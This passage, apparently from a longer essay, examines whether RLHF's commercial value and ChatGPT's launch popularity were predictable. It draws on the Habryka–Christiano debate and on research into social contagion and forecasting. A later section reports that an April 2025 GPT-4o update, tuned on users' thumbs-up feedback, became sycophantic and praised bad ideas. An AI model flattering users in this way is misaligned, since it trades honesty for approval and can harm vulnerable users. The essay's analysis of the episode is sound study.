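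OpenAI had good grounds for thinking so. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT before it became the default. Customers had to choose it, and those who had spent weeks finding prompts that worked with GPT-3 had a reason not to switch. A few heavy users can account for a lot of traffic, so this doesn't mean that half of the customers had switched. Still, what people did with their own products is better evidence than the opinions of contractors judging other people's requests.

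Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. He also predicted that further alignment work would keep making the models more capable, which is a very clear statement of the direction of the effect. Sutskever was promoting a new product, but the traffic suggests he was right about the market.

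Fortune (2022) reported that customers who had tried InstructGPT much preferred it, even though it did slightly worse on some academic benchmarks. Anyone who read that in January 2022 could have seen that a model can become more valuable to customers while scoring lower on tests. Fortune also pointed out that a smaller model is cheaper. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues concluded in their InstructGPT paper that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that time better value than training larger models.

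The InstructGPT models that customers used on the API had only supervised fine-tuning, so their popularity is evidence for the value of human feedback in a broad sense but little evidence for RLHF in particular. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI seems to have realised that these models were not trained with RLHF. In the online discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant admitted mistaking text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model and challenged the others to name anyone who had avoided the mistake between January and October 2022.

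An outsider who inferred from InstructGPT's popularity that RLHF was commercially valuable would therefore have been right partly by mistake. The pre-launch evidence for RLHF itself was that contractors preferred the full version to the supervised one. That points in the same direction but is weaker evidence of market demand.

### What Altman says he believed

Altman does remember foreseeing that people would want to talk to a language model. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), he said he had "very deeply believed" in dialogue. He said OpenAI kept trying to persuade developers to build a chatbot on its API, and built one itself when nobody quite did. By his account, the model had been available for about ten months. Tech Monitor took the developers' failure to build a chatbot as the reason OpenAI released ChatGPT.

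WebGPT and the chatbot that OpenAI showed at Microsoft's conference partly support Altman's account. But OpenAI also set its general chatbot aside for a while, which would be odd if the company believed deeply in the idea. Perhaps Altman believed in it but his colleagues didn't. A dated email to a developer would make his account much easier to confirm.

If the story is true, it is also evidence that the demand for a chatbot was not obvious. Developers on the API made their living by finding uses for language models, and they passed this one up even though OpenAI was telling them about it.

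Altman's belief was about the interface. Someone could be certain that people want to chat with a computer and have no opinion about whether RLHF is a good way to train it, so his account fails the test even if it is accurate. He came closer to passing it elsewhere in the same interview, where he complained that people treat work on capabilities and work on alignment as separate when "they're almost the same thing". Sutskever had said something very similar a year earlier, which makes Altman's remark harder to dismiss as hindsight.

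Altman also admitted to StrictlyVC that OpenAI had not known how to make money from its models. It put GPT-3 on the API, and other people found uses for it by playing around. OpenAI seems to have learnt the commercial value of human feedback in a similar way, by offering customers models trained with and without it and seeing which they used.

### Habryka's warning

Habryka said in early 2023 that, during his two years of warnings, the debate over whether RLHF research was good or bad had mainly been about whether it removed an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely, mostly because he expected the market to be efficient. Christiano's argument was that if RLHF were a commercial bottleneck, more people who cared about capabilities would have been working on it, and they weren't.

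Habryka warned that he might be misremembering the details. In his reply, Christiano neither confirmed nor denied having made this argument. He wrote that he had always held that somebody would do RLHF sooner or later. His team did it "before it was a big deal commercially", and he said others would have done it later, when it mattered. This suggests that Christiano had expected RLHF to have commercial value, and that he disagreed with Habryka about the size and timing of the effect rather than its direction.

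Online discussions from 2022 give both memories some support. In the first half of that year, one participant in a discussion about the point of RLHF research worried that RLHF was really capabilities research. This person argued that companies would adopt it by default because their products would embarrass them otherwise, so safety researchers who developed it first were helping those companies "get products to market sooner" and freeing up their time for other capabilities work. The argument is almost the same as Habryka's, including the emphasis on embarrassment, and was made at least five months before ChatGPT's release.

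In the same discussion, Christiano said he thought companies were adopting RLHF more quickly than they otherwise would have. He counted this as a success because it let researchers move on to the problems that RLHF doesn't solve. So well before the launch, at least some people on both sides agreed that alignment researchers had sped up the arrival of a technique that companies wanted, though they disagreed about whether this was good.

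In the summer of 2022, someone in another discussion asked why people who cared about safety worked on RLHF, given that critics said it was advancing dangerous capabilities. The person asking treated the criticism as already familiar. None of this proves that Habryka himself had been making the argument since 2021, but it makes his report easy to believe.

### If RLHF was so valuable, why weren't others working on it?

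The market-efficiency argument deserves a closer look, because people use it about many kinds of research. Spelt out, it goes like this:

1. If RLHF removed an important commercial bottleneck, researchers who want to make money from AI would know.
2. If they knew, they would be working on it.
3. They are not working on it.
4. So RLHF does not remove an important commercial bottleneck.

The claim that they would know is doubtful for most of the period. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. His first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. A commercially minded researcher who tried the same thing that year would have given up with good reason. Evidence that human feedback worked well for language appeared only in 2019 and 2020, and customers'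 reactions came later.

Knowing this would not have been enough either, because RLHF on a large language model also required the model, people to judge its answers and a lot of engineering. Christiano said that OpenAI's language team had to build significant infrastructure for its 2019 project, and that he had underestimated how long that would take by a factor of about 2.5. Few companies could have attempted it, and those few could instead have used supervised fine-tuning, which was simpler, or waited for OpenAI to publish its methods. Inside OpenAI, there was little reason to assign commercially minded people to RLHF while the alignment team was already doing it, so their absence may show only that the alignment team started first.

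The claim that nobody with commercial motives was working on human feedback also became less true over time. Part of Christiano's team began applying the results to products, and a separate team grew out of that effort. From then on, OpenAI was spending money on human feedback to improve something it sold.

A small calculation shows how much weight the argument can bear. Let $p$ be the probability one gives to RLHF being commercially important before looking at who works on it. Let $q$ be the probability that commercially minded researchers would be working on it if it were important, and suppose that none would if it weren't. After seeing that nobody is, the probability that it is important becomes

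$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 50 per cent. Outsiders have to know about the technique, be able to work on it and decide not to wait for someone else. If each of these has a probability of 90 per cent given the ones before, $q$ is about 73 per cent, and the absence of outsiders lowers the probability from 50 to 21 per cent. If each has a probability of 50 per cent, $q$ is 12.5 per cent, and the probability falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. These figures are invented, but the situation between 2017 and 2021 looks much closer to the second case. The argument works better in a mature industry, where many companies have the same equipment and would quickly notice a profitable improvement.

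Even if the argument had worked, it would have shown only that the effect was small. A banknote that nobody picks up may well be a small one, but it is still worth something. There was little reason to think that training a model to give answers people prefer would make it harder to sell.

Habryka also found it odd that some defenders of RLHF argued both that it would have little commercial effect and that their work on it mattered because nobody else was likely to do it. These claims are compatible, but someone who believes both can't also say that companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano's position is more consistent. If companies would have developed it a year later, doing the work early gives safety researchers an extra year to study what RLHF leaves unsolved and gives companies an extra year of better products.

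### Better products, abler models and faster development

People who say that the effect of RLHF was predictable may mean that it would improve products, that it would make models more capable, or that it would speed up AI development. Sutskever combined the first two claims in a couple of sentences, and the participant who worried about RLHF in 2022 went straight from products to the pace of capabilities research. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

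It was foreseeable by January 2022 at the latest that tuning would lead to better products, because OpenAI had customers who preferred the tuned model and an executive who said so publicly. A careful reader of the summarisation results could have inferred it in 2020. In 2017, when the only demonstrations were in simulated robots and video games, it would have been a reasonable hunch.

*Greater ability.* The record is mixed, partly because people meant different things by ability. On standard tests, RLHF helped some models and hurt others. But the tuned model was more capable for somebody typing a plain request, regardless of what an expert could get from GPT-3. In the 2022 discussion, another participant insisted that InstructGPT was no more aligned than GPT-3 and was merely better at many tasks. Christiano answered that on many inputs InstructGPT was trying to do what the user wanted and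 GPT-3 wasn't, which was what he meant by aligned. They were largely describing the same improvement. Someone could have predicted that users would get more out of the models, but there was little basis for predicting better test scores before Anthropic's results in 2022.

People predicted before the launch that RLHF would speed up AI development, but they had no data that could have settled the question. For the prediction to come true, better products have to bring in money or attention, the money has to fund research that would not have happened otherwise, and that research has to bring powerful AI closer. Each step is plausible, but each makes the effect smaller and harder to measure. In his 2023 defence of the research, Christiano argued that RLHF would become more important to companies over time, but that they would also become more certain to develop it without help. If he is right,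 the total effect of RLHF can grow while the part due to alignment researchers shrinks.

Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He called both a wild guess, and he had an obvious interest in the answer being small. But he did not claim that the effect was zero or negative, and by then he and Habryka agreed on the direction of this effect too.

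### Was it any use to know the direction?

A sceptic could accept that the direction of the effect was foreseeable but argue that foreseeing it was nearly useless. People pay for products that do what they want, so almost any alignment technique that works will make some product better. Since the prediction would be the same for nearly every project, it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

This is a good objection, but it goes a little too far. Some safety measures, such as a filter that refuses too many harmless requests, do make products less attractive. Anthropic took the possibility of an alignment tax seriously enough to address it in two papers. Before 2020, someone could reasonably have expected human feedback to produce a safer model that customers found duller and less useful.

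Knowing the direction also helped with at least one practical decision, which was what safety researchers should work on. The participant who worried about RLHF in early 2022 suggested that they leave it to the companies, which would need it anyway, and concentrate on the problems it wouldn't solve. In the summer discussion, the person who answered the question about RLHF defended the earlier work but thought that safety researchers should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback. Neither needed to know the size of the effect to give this advice. If companies have any substantial reason to develop a technique themselves, a safety researcher's time is probably better spent on something companies have no reason to develop.

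The sceptic is right, however, that the size of the effect matters for the decision that worried Habryka most, which was whether to develop RLHF at all. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT and gave RLHF at least half of the credit, which comes to at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed a few days for his own work. They were not estimating quite the same thing, since many other people worked on RLHF, but their estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, which could easily change the decision.

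The clearest evidence also came too late for that decision. By January 2022, when OpenAI could cite its customers as evidence, the basic method had been public for more than four years. Anyone who wanted to withhold it because of its commercial value would have had to do so in 2017, when the best demonstration was a simulated robot doing backflips.

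## Why was the size so hard to predict?

OpenAI's staff had good evidence from API customers that people preferred tuned models. But those customers were developers, and their choices were a poor guide to how many members of the public would talk to a chatbot. The nearest evidence of public interest was what had happened to earlier chatbots.

### Earlier chatbots

The record of public chatbots was discouraging. Reporters were still bringing up Microsoft's Tay in August 2022, when Meta released BlenderBot 3. The free chatbot, open to adults in the United States, had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. Within days it was claiming that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and repeating anti-Semitic conspiracy theories, according to Bloomberg News' *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022). Meta AI (2022) called such replies "painful" but defended the public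 demonstration as a way to build better chatbots.

The offensive replies were rare but still led to headlines about anti-Semitism. Users who gave feedback flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. Meta had tried to prevent such replies by making the chatbot change the subject when it detected a sensitive topic, and admitted that this could make the chatbot less engaging.

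Meta's Galactica did worse, and the company took the public demonstration down after three days. On 29 November, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) compared its fate to Tay's. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) explains that Meta had built Galactica for scientific work such as summarising publications and annotating proteins, so it was not much of a precedent for a general chatbot. But it failed because it made things up, which was also Schulman's main worry about ChatGPT.

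Hardly anyone noticed OpenAI's demonstration at Microsoft Build, so it caused no scandal. According to The Verge, the team still believed after the launch that the public could react to ChatGPT only with total indifference or active contempt. Chatbots had met with both reactions that year.

These failures explain why the staff expected little, and they make the typical guess look quite sensible. The closest precedent was probably BlenderBot 3, a free chatbot of similar size that Meta had released four months earlier. Meta collected 70,000 conversations in about the first three days. If people had one or two conversations each, that is roughly 35,000 to 70,000 users, which is close to what most people guessed on Slack, although nobody is known to have based a guess on BlenderBot 3.

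The team was wrong, however, to think that no chatbot had succeeded before. Zhou, Li and Gao (2018) reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that Microsoft's XiaoIce had talked with more than 660 million active users since 2014. XiaoIce was a companion rather than an assistant, and the figure comes from its makers and covers about four years, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. Still, anyone who knew about XiaoIce had a reason to think that a chatbot could attract a huge number of users.

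### Too close to the models

Agarwal gave Heaven a different explanation: people at OpenAI worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders could find them.

In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, an interviewer asks Altman why ChatGPT surprised people so much, and he says he doesn't know. He saw it as an incremental update to a model that OpenAI had been selling for two and a half years. He thought people should have been able to predict the reaction, and he wanted to work out why he had been "sort of miscalibrated". He was comparing ChatGPT with the model before it, but most of the public had never used a language model and had nothing to compare it with.

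Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the friends and relatives who tested the prototype did not work on the models, yet few of them used it every day. The developers on the API were outsiders too, and none of them had built a popular chatbot. A commenter on the transcript suggested this was because OpenAI's rules had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If so, the lack of a popular chatbot on the API was hardly evidence about demand, because OpenAI had banned many of the products that might have revealed it.

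Leike's admission that the team didn't understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity is more informative than either explanation. He made it about three months after the launch, when OpenAI could watch tens of millions of people using the product. If the team could not identify the cause then, it had little chance of doing so in November with 50 testers. In an interview excerpted by Lenny Distilled, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has since said that releasing a product is the only way to find out what people value. He has also said that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a demo and planned to wind it down after a month, according to BG2Pod. With that plan, the team had no particular reason to consider how large ChatGPT might become.

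People can forecast something without understanding it. An insurer can predict next year's car accidents without explaining any of them, because it has records of many earlier ones. OpenAI had no explanation to work from and at most a handful of earlier cases.

### Popularity that spreads from person to person

Better records might not have helped much, because people heard about ChatGPT from one another, and growth of that kind magnifies small mistakes. Suppose a chatbot starts with $N_0$ users, and in every round each existing user brings in $a$ new ones on average. After $n$ rounds the number of users is

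$$N_n = N_0(1+a)^n$$

If a chatbot starts with 1,000 users and there are two rounds a day for five days, $n$ is 10. If each user brings in one new user every two rounds, $a$ is 0.5 and the total reaches about 58,000. If each brings in one every round, $a$ is 1 and the total is just over a million. These figures are invented, but they show how being wrong by a factor of two about how often people recommend a chatbot could make someone wrong by a factor of about 18 about how many users it gets.

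Luck also matters. A product may take off because someone with a large audience happens to try it on the first day, and nobody can tell afterwards how much difference this made, because the product launches only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running eight separate copies of the same music market.

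They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The songs and the kind of people were the same in every world, so any large differences between the worlds had to come from the participants' influence on one another.

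The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made the download counts much harder to ignore. The results below come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the data.

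| Measure | Random grid | Column ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, counts hidden | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality, counts visible | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, counts hidden | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, counts visible | 0.008 | 0.013 |

Inequality here is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single song gets all the downloads. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1 per cent. In the ranked column, a song's share differed between two worlds by 1.3 percentage points on average, or about 60 per cent of the average share. When participants could not see the counts, a song's share differed between two groups by only about a fifth of the average share.

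Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among people who could not see the download counts, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Almost any other result was possible, and the best songs' market shares were the hardest to predict. Someone at OpenAI could therefore have correctly judged that ChatGPT was good and still have had very little idea how popular it would be.

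In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, researchers showed people an inverted ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that most songs' false popularity became real over time, but that the inverted ranking did not become real for the market as a whole.

Salganik and colleagues suggested that experts fail to predict hits because people influence one another's choices, so a market doesn't simply add up existing tastes. No amount of knowledge about the songs or the listeners could have removed the differences in song popularity between the experiment's separate groups of listeners. The researchers also pointed out that people seem to agree more when they know more about one another's choices, which makes a hit look predictable in retrospect.

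### How much could a perfect forecaster know?

The Music Lab worlds were small, and a sceptic might think that forecasters with far more data would do better. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried this with Twitter. They took 852 million tweets containing links, from February 2015, and tried to predict how many times people would retweet each one, using only information from before the tweet. They judged their predictions by

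$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance of success among cases that look alike in advance}}{\text{total variance of success}}$$

where success is the number of retweets. If everything that determines success is knowable in advance, cases that look alike do equally well and $R^2$ can reach 1. If success is pure luck, it is 0.

Their best model reached an $R^2$ of 0.48, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained. Information about the content explained almost nothing ($R^2$ below 0.05), even when it included how well the same link had done before. Nearly all of the model's predictive power came from the number of retweets the user's earlier tweets had received. For ChatGPT, the closest equivalent was the public's response to OpenAI's earlier chatbot, which hardly anyone had noticed.

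More data might have raised the figure, so Martin and colleagues also simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which they knew everything. They gave each product a fixed contagiousness and let it spread a thousand times from the same account. When all products were equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect information could reach an $R^2$ of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied between products by 15 per cent, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each product's contagiousness exactly. This is probably because more contagious products have larger and more variable outcomes. Real forecasters also have to estimate contagiousness. In a simulation where all products were equally contagious, increasing the error in that estimate from 20 to 30 per cent reduced $R^2$ from 0.8 to below 0.6.

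These numbers do not show that an error as large as OpenAI's was unavoidable. A few enormous successes dominate $R^2$, so a forecaster can score badly and still get the order of magnitude right most of the time. Fewer than 3 per cent of the tweets reached ten retweets, so someone who always predicted a handful of retweets would nearly always be close, but would miss every tweet that became famous.

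Forecasting gets easier once something has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, 2014) found that the growth of a photo's popularity on Facebook became easier to predict as more people reshared it, although the same photo could spread much further when one person posted it than when another did. OpenAI's revenue forecasts had the same advantage over its employees' guesses, because the company made them after ChatGPT had begun to spread. Martin and colleagues call using such early data "peeking", and it can't help someone decide whether to release a product in the first place.

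### Is a chatbot like a pop song?

One might object that a chatbot is nothing like a pop song or a tweet. People retweet a joke once and forget it, but hundreds of millions kept using ChatGPT because they found it useful. If usefulness explains the success, somebody could have assessed that usefulness in advance.

The reanalysis of Music Lab supports part of this objection. Krumme and colleagues separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Download counts influenced which songs people listened to, but whether they then downloaded a song depended on the song itself. By analogy, screenshots on Twitter could get people to try ChatGPT but could not keep them using it for three years. Willison (2025) reports 800 million monthly users in November 2025, which a lucky first week seems unlikely to explain.

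Luck continued to affect the music market over time, though. Krumme and colleagues simulated the ranked column for 100,000 listens instead of the original 2,500. People found more of the good songs, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens. But unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to about 0.008, still much higher than among people who could not see the counts. How much luck remains depends partly on what people see first. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* proves that, in a model of the same market, social influence always increases expected downloads if the website ranks songs by how well they are likely to perform rather than by raw popularity.

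The objection is therefore stronger for ChatGPT's size after three years than for its size after five days, and at least some of the staff were betting on the first week. Their task was also harder than predicting a hit in Music Lab, where songs competed for shares of an audience whose size the researchers had fixed. OpenAI's staff had to guess the size of the audience itself, which could have been anything from a few thousand enthusiasts to a large share of all internet users. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where the media cover whatever is already popular.

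### Two forecasters with the same best guess

When errors multiply, as they do in the growth formula, it makes sense to state uncertainty in factors rather than in numbers of users. A forecaster might think the true figure equally likely to be ten times higher than the best guess or ten times lower. The *lognormal distribution* expresses this. It assumes that the logarithm of the number of users, $X$, follows the familiar bell curve, and it needs only two numbers, the median $m$ and the spread $\sigma$. A forecaster who can name a 90th percentile $q_{90}$, a figure with only a one-in-ten chance of being too low, has implicitly chosen the spread:

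$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(q_{90}/m)}{1.2816}$$

The mean and the chance of exceeding any number $x$ then follow:

$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2} \qquad\qquad P(X > x) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(x/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below $z$, and 1.2816 is the point below which it puts 90 per cent.

Two employees could both give 30,000 users as their median forecast. One who was fairly sure might put the 90th percentile at 100,000, while one who was much less sure might put it at a million. These forecasts are illustrative, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have made either.

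| | Confident forecaster | Unsure forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 90th percentile | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Spread ($\sigma$) | 0.94 | 2.74 |
| Mean | About 47,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Chance of more than a million users | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 10th percentile | 9,000 | 900 |

Both employees would have posted the same number in a Slack poll. But the second expects 27 times as many users on average as the first, and thinks reaching a million users is about a thousand times more likely. If the harm from a launch grows in proportion to the number of users, the second employee should also expect 27 times as much harm.

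The second forecaster's mean is higher than their own 90th percentile because about 93 per cent of it comes from the one-in-ten chance of more than a million users. The mean is therefore very sensitive to the exact shape of the upper tail, the part of a forecast that people know least about. Excluding outcomes larger than the world's population would lower the mean by only about 3 per cent, but a different curve with the same median and 90th percentile could change it a great deal.

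The second forecaster also gave a one-in-ten chance of fewer than 900 users, which seems too pessimistic for a free chatbot from a company as well known as OpenAI. A better forecast would probably have had a long tail only towards higher numbers.

### A bad forecast or a rare outcome?

ChatGPT reached about a million users in five days. The unsure forecaster gave this a one-in-ten chance, and events with those odds are common. The confident forecaster thought it was close to impossible. The launch is therefore strong evidence that the confident forecaster was too sure, but hardly any evidence that their shared best guess was wrong.

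We can't tell whether OpenAI's employees were confident in their guesses or unsure of them, because the guesses on record are single numbers. The range of 10,000 to 50,000 in the Slack poll is the spread between different people's guesses, and each person may have been much less certain than that spread suggests. The colleagues who called a million wildly optimistic must have thought it unlikely, but people use such phrases for anything from a one-in-ten chance to a one-in-ten-thousand chance. OpenAI's limited server capacity is more consistent with confidence, though cost may also explain it.

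The fact that nearly everyone guessed too low also proves little. The employees had seen the same disappointing test and the same failed chatbots, and could read one another's guesses, so their errors were largely shared. Martin and colleagues warn that isolated predictions are a poor measure of accuracy, especially when people select them after the event, and these guesses are famous because they were wrong.

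In November 2022, a careful person could reasonably have made a best guess of tens of thousands of users, given BlenderBot 3 and the lukewarm private test. But it was unreasonable to put the chance of a million users at 1 in 10,000, because XiaoIce had already attracted hundreds of millions of people and a modest error about word of mouth could change the total by a factor of 18. A chance of around one in twenty or one in ten would have been easier to defend. An employee who believed that could still have posted a best guess of 30,000 on Slack, and would have had good reason to ask for more servers.

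## Have AI companies predicted later reactions any better?

OpenAI released ChatGPT after testing it on about 50 people, and many of its researchers had little interest in counting users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that even hiring a firm to measure ChatGPT's audience in early 2023 was controversial inside the company. By 2025 OpenAI had several hundred million users and could test a change on a small sample of them before releasing it to everyone. If its staff misjudged ChatGPT only because they had no data, their later misjudgments of how users would react should have been rarer or smaller.

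### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained at once that it was absurdly flattering. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

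The flattery came from tuning with human feedback. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores replies on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. This time it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable replies. The new signal was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

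A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training scores each reply by

$$(1-w)\times\text{main score} + w\times\text{thumbs score}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' approval. An honest reply gets 1.0 on the main score and 0.2 from the thumbs, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins as long as $w$ is below 0.36. If three separate changes each raise $w$ by 0.15, any one or two of them leave honesty ahead, but all three together put flattery ahead. These figures are invented. They illustrate why testing each change separately can miss the problem.

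OpenAI tested the combined update, and most of the results looked good. The update did well on the standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, and flattery is not that kind of harm. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

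OpenAI says that some of its expert testers, who had talked with the model at length, warned that it "felt" slightly off, and that the company had to decide whether to hold back the update on their word alone. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's review and the newspaper's account differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality had set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI overruled a fairly precise prediction rather than a vague feeling. OpenAI also did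 not require models to pass a test for flattery before launch, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI published so little about the update because it had expected users to find the change fairly subtle. That prediction was wrong, but the A/B test may have measured users' preferences quite accurately. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and most of the others may have gone on enjoying the compliments. The mistake was to assume that replies people like are also good for them, which is an old worry about reward models.

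Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the metrics looked good. But the late-March version it restored was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update, since it was available for only a few days, and they can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

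Harm of this general kind had been foreseen. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued about Replika, an AI companion app that used the company's API, after some users became dependent on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Taking GPT-4o away

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a more capable model that flattered users less. OpenAI gave no notice (Willison, 2025), and people who opened old conversations found GPT-5 answering. Many were furious, and some were grieving. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman wrote that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even if GPT-5 was better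 in most ways (NE Herald reproduces the post). Within days OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users. Altman also admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

OpenAI had expected people to welcome a simpler product. In Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Turley explained that users had repeatedly said they did not want to choose between models. He said he had also foreseen that some heavy users would want the old models, which OpenAI kept for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. He said the mistake was not realising how many such users it had on its cheaper plans.

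Turley was also surprised that people were so attached to a particular model, rather than to ChatGPT in general. By then, OpenAI had some evidence about attachment from its work with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and the heaviest users' conversations sometimes included pet names. The results suggested that some users were emotionally involved, but the research didn't test what would happen if OpenAI replaced the model they were talking to.

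Early usage figures did not show a problem. Four days after the launch, Turley said that growth looked great and matched the company's intuitions, and concluded that the data might not show how its heaviest users felt. In October, however, he declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Competition may explain much of this, but four days of data were evidently not enough to judge the reaction.

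The group that OpenAI had underestimated was a small share of its users. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would finally retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. If that is a share of about 900 million weekly users, it comes to about 900,000 people. Only paying customers could choose the model, and OpenAI had about 50 million of them, so the share among them was nearer 2 per cent. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but users got 15 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users revolting again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI is unlikely to have been surprised this time, since its own announcement had mentioned GPT-4o's warmth.

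A smaller case from December 2026 followed the same course. OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often, and some users then found that ChatGPT no longer used their names unless they asked. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected and was rolling out a fix. Complaints about flattery have also continued. In September, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users thought the flattery was as bad as ever, though the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

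### More users than anyone had planned for

OpenAI also underestimated demand for ChatGPT's new image generator, released on 25 March 2025. It had planned to open the generator to paying subscribers first and to everyone else later the same day, but demand from subscribers alone was so high that it had to postpone the free version. Altman wrote that images were far more popular than expected, "and we had pretty high expectations" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users*).

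*Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) reports that the engineers based those expectations on the growth that followed OpenAI's previous image feature, DALL-E 3, in October 2023. Instead, 100 million new users signed up in a week, many of them in India, where celebrities were sharing pictures of themselves in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, called the launch "orders of magnitude larger" than anything OpenAI had seen. He gave no figures, so he may not have meant that it was literally a hundred times larger.

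The forecast was bad, but the consequences were milder than in November 2022. ChatGPT slowed down but had no major outage, because the engineers had spent months testing it under heavy load and separating its systems. Over a few days and nights, they also rebuilt the image generator so that free users' requests could queue until computers were available.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and changes software at a user's request. It began as a side project by an employee, Boris Cherny, whose first internal post about it got two likes, according to the interview summary *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*. Engineers across the company then started using it. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

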